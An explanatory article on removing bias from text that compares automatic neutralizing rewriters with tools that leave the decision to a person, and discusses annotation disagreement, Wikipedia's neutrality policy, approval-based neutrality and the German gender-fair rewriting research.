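# Removing bias from text: automatic rewriting compared with tools that leave the decision to a person

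## What text de-biasing is and how the work can be divided

Text de-biasing means changing a piece of writing to remove a bias that someone has decided it should not have. Editors at newspapers, encyclopedias and publishing houses have long done this by hand, and researchers have now built software to do some or all of the work. Some programs rewrite sentences automatically. Others mark words that may be biased, or chart how a manuscript treats its characters, and leave the writer to decide what to change.

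*Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2019) opens with a headline that illustrates the task, "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician." "Expose" is a factive verb, meaning that it presupposes the truth of what follows. A reader who accepts the headline therefore accepts, without seeing any argument, that the late US senator lacked principles. The researchers' software changed "exposed" to "described." Both versions report that someone holds a low opinion of McCain, but the headline writer endorses that opinion only in the first.

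Computer scientists also use "debiasing" for changes to a model itself. Many language programs represent each word as a word embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects which other words tend to appear near it. Ghai (2023), in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, explains that a strong link between "she" and "mother" is worth keeping, while one between "she" and "teacher" is a stereotype. Weakening the second link changes the model's numbers but not any published text. Pryzant and colleagues call their own task "neutralizing" to distinguish it from debiasing a model. *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* (2023), a paper on gendered language, similarly distinguishes rewriting models, which turn any input text into a gender-fair version, from methods that rebalance the training data or alter the training algorithm.

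Removing bias from text is not fully separate from removing bias from models, because an automatic rewriter is itself a model. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) warns that rewriting techniques are prone to bias of their own. Any bias in the model can therefore end up in the text it was meant to clean.

### Kinds of bias in a text

The McCain headline is a case of what Pryzant and colleagues call epistemological bias, wording that changes how believable a statement seems, often by presupposing that it is true. In another example, from their collection of Wikipedia edits, an editor changed a description of an author's books from "revealing" a vast world conspiracy to "alleging" one.

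Framing bias is easier to spot because the opinion is in the word itself. One Wikipedia article described a video game's gameplay as "pilfered from" another game until an editor changed the phrase to "based on." Another article called Go "the deepest game in the world," which became "one of the deepest games." The new wording is arguably still an opinion, though a more cautious one.

Demographic bias is an assumption about a group of people. "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity" presupposes that programmers are men. Using "mankind" to mean everyone makes a similar but milder assumption.

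These kinds of bias can overlap. *Subjective Multi-Bias Detection with Large Language Models* (Li and Zhu, 2026), which uses the same three kinds, includes a sentence that recommends Tofurkey, a meat substitute, as "ideal" for a formal meal if the guests have ethical reasons to avoid meat. The sentence counts as both framing and demographic bias in the paper's data.

Stereotyped portrayal is harder to locate in any single sentence. A novelist can make the women charming and helpless and the men able throughout a book without writing a line that an editor would remove. Ghai's dissertation includes DramatVis Personae, a tool that helps fiction writers see such patterns. In *Anna Karenina*, the adjectives it collects for Dolly include "charming," "jealous" and "helpless," while those for Vronsky include "stubborn" and "able." In a retelling of *Sleeping Beauty*, the prince is mentioned more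 often than the princess. Tolstoy may well have intended the contrast between his characters, and whether either pattern is a fault is a literary judgment.

Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, distinguish 38 types of bias at the sentence level alone, grouped into six families. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026), a paper on news analysis, also lists two kinds of bias that don't depend on wording. These are selection, meaning what editors choose to report or leave out, and depth, meaning how much space each side receives. A newspaper that printed every accusation against McCain and none against his opponents would be biased even if every headline used the neutral verb "described," and a tool that checks one sentence at a time would miss this bias.

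### Classifiers, language models and the neutral point of view

Many tools find bias with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, such as sentences marked "biased" or "not biased," by adjusting its internal settings until its output comes close to the labels. For a new sentence, the classifier returns a probability for each category. Some classifiers score whole sentences and others score every word. Suppose a word-level classifier gives "exposed" a 0.8 probability of being biased and "politician" 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the software flags only "exposed" as possibly biased. With a threshold of 0.05, it flags both words. The developer usually chooses the threshold, rather than the person who wrote the text.

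A language model is a program that predicts words from other words. According to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, large language models acquire much of their knowledge of language and the world by repeatedly predicting the next word in a vast body of text. If the verb is missing from the McCain headline, such a model can estimate how likely "described," "seen" or "exposed" would be in the gap. A likely word may not be neutral, so developers train the model further on pairs of biased and edited sentences, or put instructions in the prompt, the text that the model receives as input.

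A language model can also serve as the base of a classifier. Li and Zhu added a few trainable layers to an existing model and wrote one prompt for each kind of bias. Each prompt contains a one-sentence definition of the bias, one example (for framing, "New York is the greatest state in the northeastern United States") and a question about whether a new sentence has the same bias.

Several of the datasets behind these systems come from Wikipedia, where editors work under a policy called neutral point of view (NPOV). Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, a guide from the Wikimedia Foundation and Northwestern University, that the policy has two parts, tone and due weight. The tone rule is that editors should not state opinions as facts or facts as opinions. "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" breaks this rule because it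 presents a fact as an opinion. Due weight means that an article covers each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources.

An article can be neutral in this sense without taking a position halfway between two sides. An article about the Earth, for example, doesn't have to give any weight to the belief that it is flat. Where reliable sources disagree, editors describe the controversy without resolving it, and they may use a biased source if it is reliable about the facts. Johnson and colleagues consider due weight just as important as tone and often much harder to assess. Due weight also depends on the whole article, so a program that sees only one sentence can help with tone at most.

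### Four decisions

Before "exposed" becomes "described," someone or something has to settle four matters.

The first is the bias standard: the rule, word list, labelled data or personal judgment that determines which wording counts as biased. Naming the type of bias is not enough to set the standard, because even "linguistic bias" has several established definitions. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) compare three in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*: biased word choice, grammar that manipulates who appears to act, and demeaning labels. If the standard is word choice, the problem in the McCain headline is "exposed," and changing it to "described" fixes it. If the standard is agency, the problem is that the headline leaves out who did the exposing, which the change does not fix. An editor concerned with demeaning labels would probably object to "unprincipled politician,"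 which the change also leaves in place.

Standards also differ in how much they allow for context. FairText, a writing assistant that Ghai proposed for everyday texts such as emails, relies partly on a list of gendered words, such as "mankind", to avoid in any context. Wikipedia doesn't forbid any words, but it advises editors to use certain expressions with care.

The next step is to find the passages, for which FairText combines three methods. It searches the text for words on the list, uses a classifier to flag sentences whose probability of bias exceeds a threshold, and uses coreference resolution to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. It can then flag "his" when it refers to "a professor," for example.

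None of these methods helps when the right edit depends on facts outside the text. If the headline "Treasurer exposed as embezzler" appears the day after a court convicted the treasurer, "exposed as" still presupposes that the treasurer is an embezzler, but here that is true. Changing it to "described as" would present an established fact as someone's opinion. A program given only the headline cannot take the conviction into account.

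The third decision is the new wording, and there is usually more than one option. "Called" would work about as well as "described," but "revealed" would be no better than "exposed" because it presupposes just as much. An editor might prefer to name the critic, as in "Rival calls McCain unprincipled." This is arguably the best repair because it tells readers whose opinion they are getting, but it requires a fact that the headline does not contain, and a program that made one up would do more damage than the original verb. Human editors also change more than they need to. The Wikipedia editor who revised the sentence about the programmer and "his career" made it plural, which solved the problem, but also changed "usually" to "often," which had nothing to do with gender.

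The last step, which may be skipped, is approval by a reviewer, the writer or editor who accepts, changes or dismisses what a tool flags or proposes. A careful reviewer can catch a bad replacement or dismiss a mistaken flag, but omissions are harder to catch at this stage. If the bias standard doesn't cover the word "exposed," the software won't flag it or propose a replacement, so the reviewer has nothing to approve or reject.

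### Who makes each decision

Designs differ in how they divide these decisions between people and software. An end-to-end rewriter takes in a text and returns a changed version, with no human decision in between. A human-in-the-loop tool flags or measures bias or makes suggestions, and a person decides whether and how to change the text. Some of these tools also propose replacements, which makes a considerable difference, so the table treats them separately.

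| Decision | End-to-end rewriter | Tool that proposes wording | Tool that only shows evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias standard | Developer, through rules or training data | Developer; the reviewer can overrule it case by case | Writer, within what the developer chose to measure |
| Finding the passages | Software | Software flags; the reviewer can dismiss a flag | Software displays patterns; the writer judges which are a problem |
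| New wording | Software | Software proposes; the reviewer accepts or changes it | Writer |
| Approval | Nobody | Reviewer | Writer |

People exercise judgment in all three designs, but at different times. Pryzant and colleagues trained their rewriter on the past choices of Wikipedia editors, so those editors set its standard years earlier, while working on other sentences. A newspaper that ran its headlines through the system would have no say in that standard. The developer of a tool that only shows evidence also has some influence over the standard. For example, a developer who displays the adjectives attached to each character has already decided that adjectives are worth a writer's attention.

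FairText belongs in the middle column. Much like a spell checker, it highlights a word and shows alternatives in a small window when the writer hovers over it. Ghai considered having the program make the changes itself but decided against it, partly because writers who see the highlights may come to notice their own habits.

UnBias-Plus, a more recent tool (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026), can be a review assistant or an automatic rewriter, depending on how it is used. It marks each suspect passage and gives the type of bias, a severity score, an explanation and a suggested replacement. It also produces a neutral rewrite of the whole text. Its developers want people to use it as a review assistant and not as a final authority, and it works that way when a reviewer weighs each suggestion. But an editor on a deadline who copies the full rewrite without reading it is using it as an end-to-end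 rewriter in practice.

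## Who decides what counts as bias

When an editor pastes an article into a tool such as UnBias-Plus, other people have already decided what counts as bias. A tool's standard can come from a word list, labels from paid annotators, a community's past edits, a written policy or the user's own settings. Some of these sources let the user see and change the standard, while others make that nearly impossible.

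### Where a standard comes from

A word list is the easiest standard to inspect. A writer can open it, see that "mankind" is there and, if the developer permits, delete the entry. Whoever compiled the list decides what counts as bias, and the main weakness is that a word can be biased in one sentence and fair in another. *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) gives two examples from Wikipedia. An editor changed "pointed out" to "said" in a sentence about a conspiracy theory, and an editor changed "clearly states" to "points out" in a sentence about slavery. "Point out" implies that a claim is true, which suits a statement about the cruelty of slavery better than a disputed argument about a conspiracy.

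Word lists also miss a great deal. The same researchers collected 230 sentences in which Wikipedia editors had changed a single word for neutrality. Wikipedia's own list of words to avoid picked out that word in only 10% of them.

Labels from paid annotators cover more cases but are harder to inspect. For *MBIC*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) collected 1,700 sentences from US news articles. They hired 784 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each sentence to ten of them. A sentence counted as biased if more than half said it was. The annotators also highlighted biased words, earning a small bonus for each word that someone else also highlighted and losing a small amount for each word that nobody else did. The researchers wanted to stop people from highlighting everything, but the scheme also rewarded annotators for guessing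 what others would find biased and penalized them for well-founded objections that nobody else raised.

*Dbias* (2022), a software package for detecting and reducing bias in news articles, relies mainly on MBIC. A newspaper that installed it would apply the judgment of those 784 people, of whom 44.3% leaned left and 26.7% leaned right, according to *Voices in a Crowd* (2024). MBIC's labels are public, so the newspaper could look them up, but to change the standard it would have to pay for new labels and retrain the classifier.

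Sometimes a model proposes the label and the annotator only checks it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes a shift toward this practice. Annotators who check labels tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more work. The standard for what counts as bias then comes partly from the model, although the labels are credited to a human.

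Pryzant and colleagues trained the classifier in their rewriter on past Wikipedia edits, so they didn't need to hire anyone to label words. They counted a word as biased if an editor had changed or deleted it in an edit made for neutrality, and as unbiased if the editor had left it alone. The researchers published these edits, so users can read them but not vote on them. This rule also labels some words as biased when the change had nothing to do with bias. For example, an editor replaced "the Battle of Bassorah" with "the Battle of the Camel," so "Bassorah" was labeled as biased. Pryzant and colleagues checked 500 sentence pairs by hand and found that 5.6% were noise of this sort.

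A deeper problem is that Wikipedia's policy doesn't require every edit to be neutral. Johnson and colleagues explain that neutrality is supposed to emerge from many edits by people who disagree. One editor may push an article too far in one direction before another pulls it back, and both edits count as correct in a dataset built from single edits. The edits in Pryzant's data also run from 2004 to 2019, and in the early years Wikipedia's editors were still working out their rules on tone and sources.

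A written policy looks more transparent, but a user who reads it still can't tell how the model applies it, and two models may apply the same definition differently. Li and Zhu put one-sentence definitions of bias in the prompt, where anyone with access can read and reword them. Many people will instead ask a chatbot to "make this neutral" without saying what they mean, so the company's own policy applies by default. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI promises a ChatGPT that is "objective by default, with the user in control." Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, for "political even-handedness," which means treating competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis." Taken literally, equal depth conflicts with Wikipedia's due weight, under which a minority view gets less space. Both companies wrote these policies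 for conversations about politics, but the same models also edit text.

The user's own settings are the easiest to change. Ghai's DramatVis Personae lets the writer assign social identities to each character and add new ones, such as profession. One version of Pryzant's rewriter lets the user choose which word to neutralize. The researchers tried it on a sentence that held a man responsible for "the assassination of Carlos Marighella," a Brazilian guerrilla leader, and for "the Lapa massacre." When they selected "assassination," the software changed it to "killing" and kept "massacre," and when they selected "massacre," it changed that to "incident" and kept "assassination." Users can therefore apply their own standard, but any bias in which words they select also affects the result.

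### How much people disagree

Who sets the standard matters less if most people would set the same one. Recasens and colleagues tested this with their 230 sentences. They gave each sentence to ten workers on Mechanical Turk, along with Wikipedia's definition of a biased statement and two examples, and asked them to type the one word that caused the bias. Individual answers matched the editor's word 30% of the time, and the most popular answer for each sentence matched it 37% of the time.

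The workers often disagreed with each other as well as with the editors, whose training they may have lacked. Pairs of workers picked the same word 41% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from random picks. For most sentences, the top word got between four and six of the ten votes. One worker complained that some of the biases "seemed very slight if existent at all."

Pryzant and colleagues later ran a similar test with 3,000 workers, who matched the editors 54% of the time. The team's classifier, trained on about 50,000 sentences that editors had changed, scored 76%. That score measures agreement with Wikipedia editors, so it does not show that the software is better than people at finding bias. Training on so many of the editors' changes is a very good way to pick up their habits, including any that other people would dispute.

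MBIC's annotators scored only 0.21 for agreement on whether a sentence was biased, on a commonly used scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement followed politics, as people with similar political views agreed more, especially liberals. Low scores are common in subjective work. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites 0.27 for a dataset of emotions and 0.46 for one of hate speech.

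Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) looked for the causes in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They studied toxicity, meaning offensive or racist language, which overlaps with demographic bias but is usually cruder. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their politics and beliefs. The more conservative the raters were, the less racist they found posts that demeaned Black people (a correlation of −0.44, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Scores on a scale of racist beliefs had a stronger correlation with these ratings, at −0.57. In a second study with 571 posts, conservative raters gave higher racism ratings to posts in African American English, a dialect that some people mistake for rudeness.

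Such differences may end up in software. Sap and colleagues compared their participants' ratings with the scores of Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high on the racist-beliefs scale and at 0.17 with those of people low on it. This result is suggestive at best, since the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and the researchers call the comparison a pilot.

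Researchers have tried opposite ways of handling annotators' political views. *You Are What You Read* (2026), a dataset of Hindi political news, used only annotators with no leaning toward any party, politician or ideology. An earlier Hindi dataset, described in the same paper, used two native speakers with opposing views. Someone who follows politics closely enough to notice slant but has no political leanings may be hard to find. Using two annotators with opposing views at least makes the disagreement visible, although one person per side is a small sample.

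### What a majority vote discards

Suppose five annotators read the sentence "The minister finally admitted that the scheme had failed." Three call it biased and two do not. Under a majority vote, the dataset records "biased," just as it would if all five had agreed.

The majority label omits the annotators' reasons as well as the two dissenting votes. Perhaps two annotators objected to "finally," which implies that the minister was slow, and a third objected to "admitted," which implies guilt. The two dissenters may have been the only ones who knew that the minister had denied the failure for a year, which would make both words fair. A classifier trained on the label has no access to this information.

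The label also depends on which annotators happen to be chosen. If 60% of all potential annotators would call a sentence biased, a random panel of five has about a 68% chance of containing a majority who would. Almost a third of panels would therefore record the same sentence as "not biased." *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that if the same phrase appears in two sentences and different people label each one, the majorities may go opposite ways. The training data then contains contradictory labels even if each annotator applied the same standard throughout.

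An odd number of annotators can make disagreement look like consensus. In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) had eight trained annotators label MBIC's 1,700 sentences, and 9% of the sentences ended without a majority. For the full BABE dataset of 3,700 sentences, they used five annotators per sentence, and every sentence had a majority because five people who must answer yes or no cannot tie. Agreement was almost the same in both cases, at 0.39 with eight annotators and 0.40 with five.

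Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues propose training a model to predict each annotator's answer separately, with any vote on those answers taken only at the end. On seven tasks involving hate speech and emotions, this performed as well as or better than training on majority labels. The spread of the predicted answers also indicated where real annotators had disagreed better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty did.

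With a model like this, a human-in-the-loop tool could show the reviewer that three out of five people would probably object to "finally admitted," and perhaps which three. An end-to-end rewriter can't use a split in the same way, because it must either change the words or leave them.

### Experts, communities and separate groups

Instead of counting everybody's vote, a dataset can rely on experts. The BABE annotators were master's students with high grades, at least six months of experience with media bias and detailed written guidelines. During their first weeks they met weekly to defend their labels, and the researchers threw out the work of one annotator who couldn't. As a result, the students applied a stricter standard than MBIC's crowd, labelling 44% of the 1,700 sentences as biased, compared with the crowd's 60%. At least 272 sentences therefore counted as biased for the crowd but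 not for the students.

Trained annotators give a tool more consistent labels, and they can say why they chose them. But they agree partly because they learned the same guidelines, and their agreement doesn't show that the guidelines are right. The researchers also expected their experts to be politically neutral when labelling, but acknowledge that they can't guarantee this. Even specialists often need to negotiate. For *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three experienced researchers independently marked biased words in short news statements. They agreed on 119 words and had to discuss another 97 that only two of them had marked. If the aim is to avoid misleading the public, it's not obvious that the public's reading should count for less than a specialist's.

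Community debate, as on Wikipedia, requires people to give their reasons in public and lets others reopen the question. It can also adapt the standard to the subject. Editors on English Wikipedia, for example, demand stronger sources for biomedical articles. But standards vary between communities. Johnson and colleagues count a formal neutrality policy in 126 of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions, and editors interpret it differently. The people who take part also aren't a cross-section of readers. In Pryzant's data, editors with less than a month of experience made 15% of the neutrality edits, compared with 34% of edits in general. That may mean that neutrality takes practice, that established editors dominate the debate, or both. Most newspapers and publishers also have no such community.

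A third option is to keep separate standards for separate groups. The best argument for this is that a majority vote can overrule the annotators who best understand the language. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which people from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled tweets differently from graduate students. Such people are rare on crowdwork sites, so a majority vote there would nearly always go against them.

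It is less clear how to group the raters. Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white raters in how offensive they found posts in African American English, so race may not be a useful division for judging them. *Beyond Majority Voting* instead groups annotators by how much they agree with one another. But this could group together people who share racist beliefs, and few publishers would want to give them their own standard. A newspaper editor can use separate standards to see who is likely to object to a headline, but still has to choose one wording for all readers.

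### Maximum equal approval

Stray (2025), a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that an AI system asked about a controversial topic should give the answer with "maximum equal approval." This means that as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on each side. People don't have to agree with the answer or prefer it to one that takes their side.

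The definition needs both conditions. Equality alone would allow a text that everyone hates, and total approval alone might favor a text that one side loves and the other finds insulting.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve). Some were the models' default answers. For others, the researchers told OpenAI's GPT to argue for one side or to write a "balanced" answer, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs.

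| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The 2026 paper turns the definition into a procedure. The first step discards any answer if another does better with one side and at least as well with the other. This removes the default answer from Grok, xAI's model, because both sides preferred the balanced answer. The second step picks, from the remaining answers (the Pareto frontier), the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores, |s₁ − s₂|. This is the balanced answer, with a gap of 0.01. When applied to each issue separately, the procedure picked the balanced answer on 60% of them.

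Encouragingly, people who disagreed about abortion or guns could often approve of the same text. On average, approval was less than 10% lower for a balanced answer than for one that took the reader's side. But on abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26%. The researchers attribute large drops like this to people who objected to including the other side at all. One participant wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

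An editor could borrow the rule, though neither paper is about editing. To choose between "illegal aliens" and "undocumented immigrants," a newspaper could ask people on both sides of the immigration debate whether an article using each term represents them fairly. It couldn't run a survey for every sentence, but Stray suggests training a model to predict how each side would answer. The standard for bias would then depend on labelled data again, with approval ratings in place of bias labels.

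Someone also has to decide who the sides are. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. Stray would usually leave out the case for a flat Earth but might include it for a user who believes it. The rule does not protect a group too small to count as a side. An article that stereotypes a small religious minority could pass with high and equal approval from liberals and conservatives.

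Stray describes the rule as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view, but the two can give different results because due weight is based on reliable sources, while equal approval is based on people's opinions. If nearly all the reliable sources support one view and the public is evenly split, a Wikipedia article should strongly favor that view, while an answer with equal approval would probably give more room to the other. Stray and colleagues avoided most such cases by choosing questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Text de-biasing can't avoid questions of fact, because whether a disputed word is biased often depends on what is true, as with "exposed" in the McCain headline.

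Stray offers the rule only as a default when nobody has better knowledge. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) similarly argues that true political neutrality is impossible for AI and developers can only approximate it.

### Biases that seem too plain for a vote

When bias is obvious, it hardly matters whom a developer asks. An editor does not need a survey to remove a racial slur from a news report. Sap's results partly support this point. Both Black and white raters found the anti-Black posts offensive, with Black raters giving an average score of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59. Experts, Wikipedia editors and most of the public would agree in cases like these, and a word list may be enough to handle them.

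However, the raters who scored high on racist beliefs found the same posts less offensive. Anyone who calls the bias obvious is therefore saying that those raters are wrong. That is reasonable, but it is a moral judgment rather than a result of counting votes, and it would still hold if most annotators held racist beliefs. A developer who builds that judgment into a tool has written a rule, and users should be able to see it.

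Even a clear case of bias may not stay clear when software applies the same rule to new text. Some Black speakers use one anti-Black slur among themselves in a friendly way. When posts in African American English contained it, conservative raters judged them significantly more racist than other raters did. A historian quoting a segregationist might need the same word. A word list would flag every one of these uses, and an end-to-end rewriter that followed the list would falsify the historian's quotation.

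### The Roald Dahl edits

The same dispute about standards can arise without software. In February 2023, *The Daily Telegraph* reported that the publisher Puffin had made hundreds of changes in new editions of Roald Dahl's children's books. Augustus Gloop in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* was now "enormous" instead of "fat." In *The Witches*, a witch posing as an ordinary woman might now work as a "top scientist" rather than a supermarket cashier.

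Human editors were in charge throughout, but people disagreed about who should have made the decisions. Dahl had died in 1990. Puffin worked with the Roald Dahl Story Company, which manages the rights and had belonged to Netflix since 2021, and with Inclusive Minds, an organization that advises on representation in children's books. The novelist Salman Rushdie called the changes "absurd censorship." Both sides could cite Dahl's own revision of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. The first edition portrayed the Oompa-Loompas, the factory's workers, as African pygmies. After critics called this racist, Dahl was willing to rewrite them, but he chose the new words himself.

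Puffin's process was close to an expert standard, with the added approval of a rights holder. The public debated the changes only after a newspaper had compared the editions. About a week later, Puffin announced that it would also sell the books with their original text, in effect setting separate standards for separate readers. Parents who buy the books can now choose between the two versions, but a child who borrows one from a school library gets whichever version the librarian ordered.

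## How automatic rewriters work

An automatic rewriter applies a standard that its developer built in beforehand, whereas Puffin's editors could discuss each change to Dahl's books before making it. To build in the standard, some developers train a model on pairs of biased and corrected sentences, while others start with a large language model that can already edit text.

### Neutralizers trained on Wikipedia edits

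Training a rewriter on pairs of text from before and after editing requires tens of thousands of pairs. Few newspapers publish their drafts, but Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles and the notes in which editors explain their changes. Pryzant and colleagues searched this record for edits that editors had justified by the neutrality policy and found 423,823 revisions.

Many of these revisions also made other kinds of changes, so the researchers discarded any that changed more than one sentence, fixed spelling or grammar, added references, or replaced more than half the words. From the rest they built the Wiki Neutrality Corpus (WNC), which contains about 181,000 sentences, each with its edited version. They also kept about 386,000 neighboring sentences that the editors had left alone, as examples of neutral text.

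The filters removed a lot of noise, but they also limited what a model can learn from the corpus. For example, an editor might correct a one-sided article about a dam by adding a sourced paragraph on the villagers it displaced. This is a good way to restore due weight, but the corpus excludes it because it changes more than one sentence and adds a reference. The researchers trained their own systems on an even narrower sample, the roughly 54,000 pairs in which the editor had changed or deleted a single word.

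The system that changed "exposed" to "described" in the McCain headline has two parts, a detector and an editing network. The detector uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects the words around it. It also uses the article's topic and whether the word appears on existing lists of words such as factive verbs or hedges. From these it calculates the probability that the word is biased. Context can change the result. The software left "dominant" alone in a sentence about a boxer's performance but deleted it from one about "other dominant peoples."

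The editing network works much like translation software. It converts each word of the sentence into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and then produces a new sentence one word at a time, either copying a word from the original or choosing another from its vocabulary. The researchers first trained it on sentences that Wikipedia's editors had left unchanged. They shuffled the words slightly, dropped about a quarter of them and had the network restore the original, to teach it how neutral sentences usually read.

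A short formula connects the two parts:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + pᵢ · v

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of word number i, and pᵢ is the detector's probability that this word is biased. The last term, v, is a list of numbers that the system learns during training. It is the same for every word and signals that a word needs changing. Suppose the detector gives "exposed" a probability of 0.8 and "politician" 0.1. The software adds 80% of v to the hidden state of "exposed" but only 10% to that of "politician," which makes the network much more likely to replace the first word and copy the second. Users who choose which word to neutralize replace the detector's probabilities with their own.

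Pryzant and colleagues also built a simpler system with no separate detector. BERT processes the sentence and passes its output directly to the network that writes the new sentence. This version is easier to train, but it doesn't produce probabilities that a person could inspect or override.

The two systems did about equally well on 1,000 test sentences. The one with a detector produced exactly the same sentence as the Wikipedia editor 45.8% of the time, and the simpler one 44.9%. A program that only deleted the word the detector had picked out matched the editor 38.2% of the time, so deleting one word was enough for most of these matches.

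Exact match is a harsh test because a sentence usually has more than one neutral wording. The researchers examined 50 errors. In 42% of them, the software made a different change from the editor's, but four-fifths of those changes still removed the bias. In another 38%, the software failed to change the sentence. For example, it left a statement that Hotmail accounts "were upgraded" to Outlook, where the editor had preferred "changed." Crowdworkers who didn't know which sentence was the original rated the output of the system with a detector 0.47 points less biased than the original, on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the editors' versions 0.55 points less biased.

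The results were mixed on other kinds of text. In one headline, "Zuckerberg claims" became "Zuckerberg says," which is a reasonable change. But "Activists have filed a lawsuit" became "Critics have filed a lawsuit," which is arguably no more neutral and may not be true.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Single-word edits make up less than a third of the corpus and are probably the easiest to imitate. In *Towards Detection of Subjective Bias using Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Dadu, Pant and Mamidi (2020) used the whole corpus, including the longer edits, but tried only to tell biased sentences from edited ones. Their best combination of models was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

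However, developers still use the corpus and the detector. *Multimodal Political Bias Identification and Neutralization* (2025) describes a system that runs Pryzant's detector on political news articles, blanks out the biased words and has another model fill the gaps, with the articles' pictures as extra input.

*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) combines a model trained on the corpus with a large language model. The software writes a news article from a Reddit discussion, and a classifier trained on BABE flags the biased sentences. The corpus-trained model rewrites these, and if a sentence still isn't neutral enough, a GPT model rewrites it again. The user can then click a button to put the new sentences into the article.

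Ghosh and colleagues report that the smaller model alone reduced bias by 84.7%, and that the combination reduced it by 91.5%. These figures measure the drop in the classifier's own probability that a text is biased. A fall from 0.80 to 0.12, for example, counts as an 85% reduction. This is a useful check that the rewriter has an effect, but it doesn't show that a reader would find the new sentence neutral.

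### Gender-fair rewriters

Some rewriters target only one demographic bias, the use of masculine words for people of any gender. In English this mostly concerns pronouns and a few job titles, but software can still make mistakes. A program that changes "she knows" to "they know" must also change the verb, and it must change "her" to "their" or "them" depending on the sentence. Earlier researchers wrote rules for these cases, applied them to ordinary text and trained a model on the results.

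German needs far more rules, because its nouns, articles and adjectives also mark gender. Some words are ambiguous too. "Leiter" can mean a leader or a ladder, and only the leader needs a gender-fair form. For *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, researchers in Zurich and Edinburgh avoided writing such rules by creating their training pairs backwards:

1. They searched a large collection of web pages for German sentences in which somebody had already used a gender-fair form, such as "Lehrer:innen" for teachers of all genders.
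2. They used translation software to put each sentence into English, where "teachers" has no gender.
3. They had similar software translate the English back into German. In a check of 100 sentences, about 90% of the gender-fair forms came back as masculine ones, such as "Lehrer."
4. They put only the masculine word into the original sentence, so that the two versions differed in gender and nothing else.
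5. They trained a model to turn the masculine version into the original.

The method uses a bias in the translation software, which tends to treat a "teacher" as a man. In these pairs, the model's target is a sentence that a person wrote, so a clumsy translation is less likely to spoil the model's output. The researchers got 8.8 million pairs this way. They also added sentences that needed no change, so the model would learn to leave some text alone.

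They tested the model on 1,200 sentences from German newspapers of the 1990s. In its output, 13.18% of the words differed from a gender-fair reference version, compared with 20.56% in the original sentences, so the model reduced the difference by a little more than a third. An older program with handwritten rules scored 15.01%. It handled masculine forms better than the model did, but it sometimes moved sentences with feminine forms further from the reference. The same team's English model got fewer than 0.5% of the words wrong.

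The German output had errors in about one word in eight, so it would need a lot of correction before publication. To find out whether people would still consider it an improvement, the researchers recruited 294 volunteers through groups that oppose gender discrimination. Each volunteer read six paragraphs, some original, some rewritten by the model and some rewritten by a person. They rated how far they agreed that each paragraph was gender-fair, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

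| Version | Mean rating | Range across the six paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.79 | 1.27–2.25 |
| Rewritten by the model | 2.93 | 1.86–3.71 |
| Rewritten by a person | 3.98 | 3.67–4.21 |

The model's version beat the original for every paragraph, but the size of the improvement varied a lot. Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they agreed that they would prefer an error-free text that isn't gender-fair to a gender-fair one with mistakes. About 68% disagreed and 17% agreed. The question was general, though, and nobody had to choose between two actual texts. People who belong to such groups also probably care more about gender-fair language than most readers do, and a newspaper's copy editor might well answer differently.

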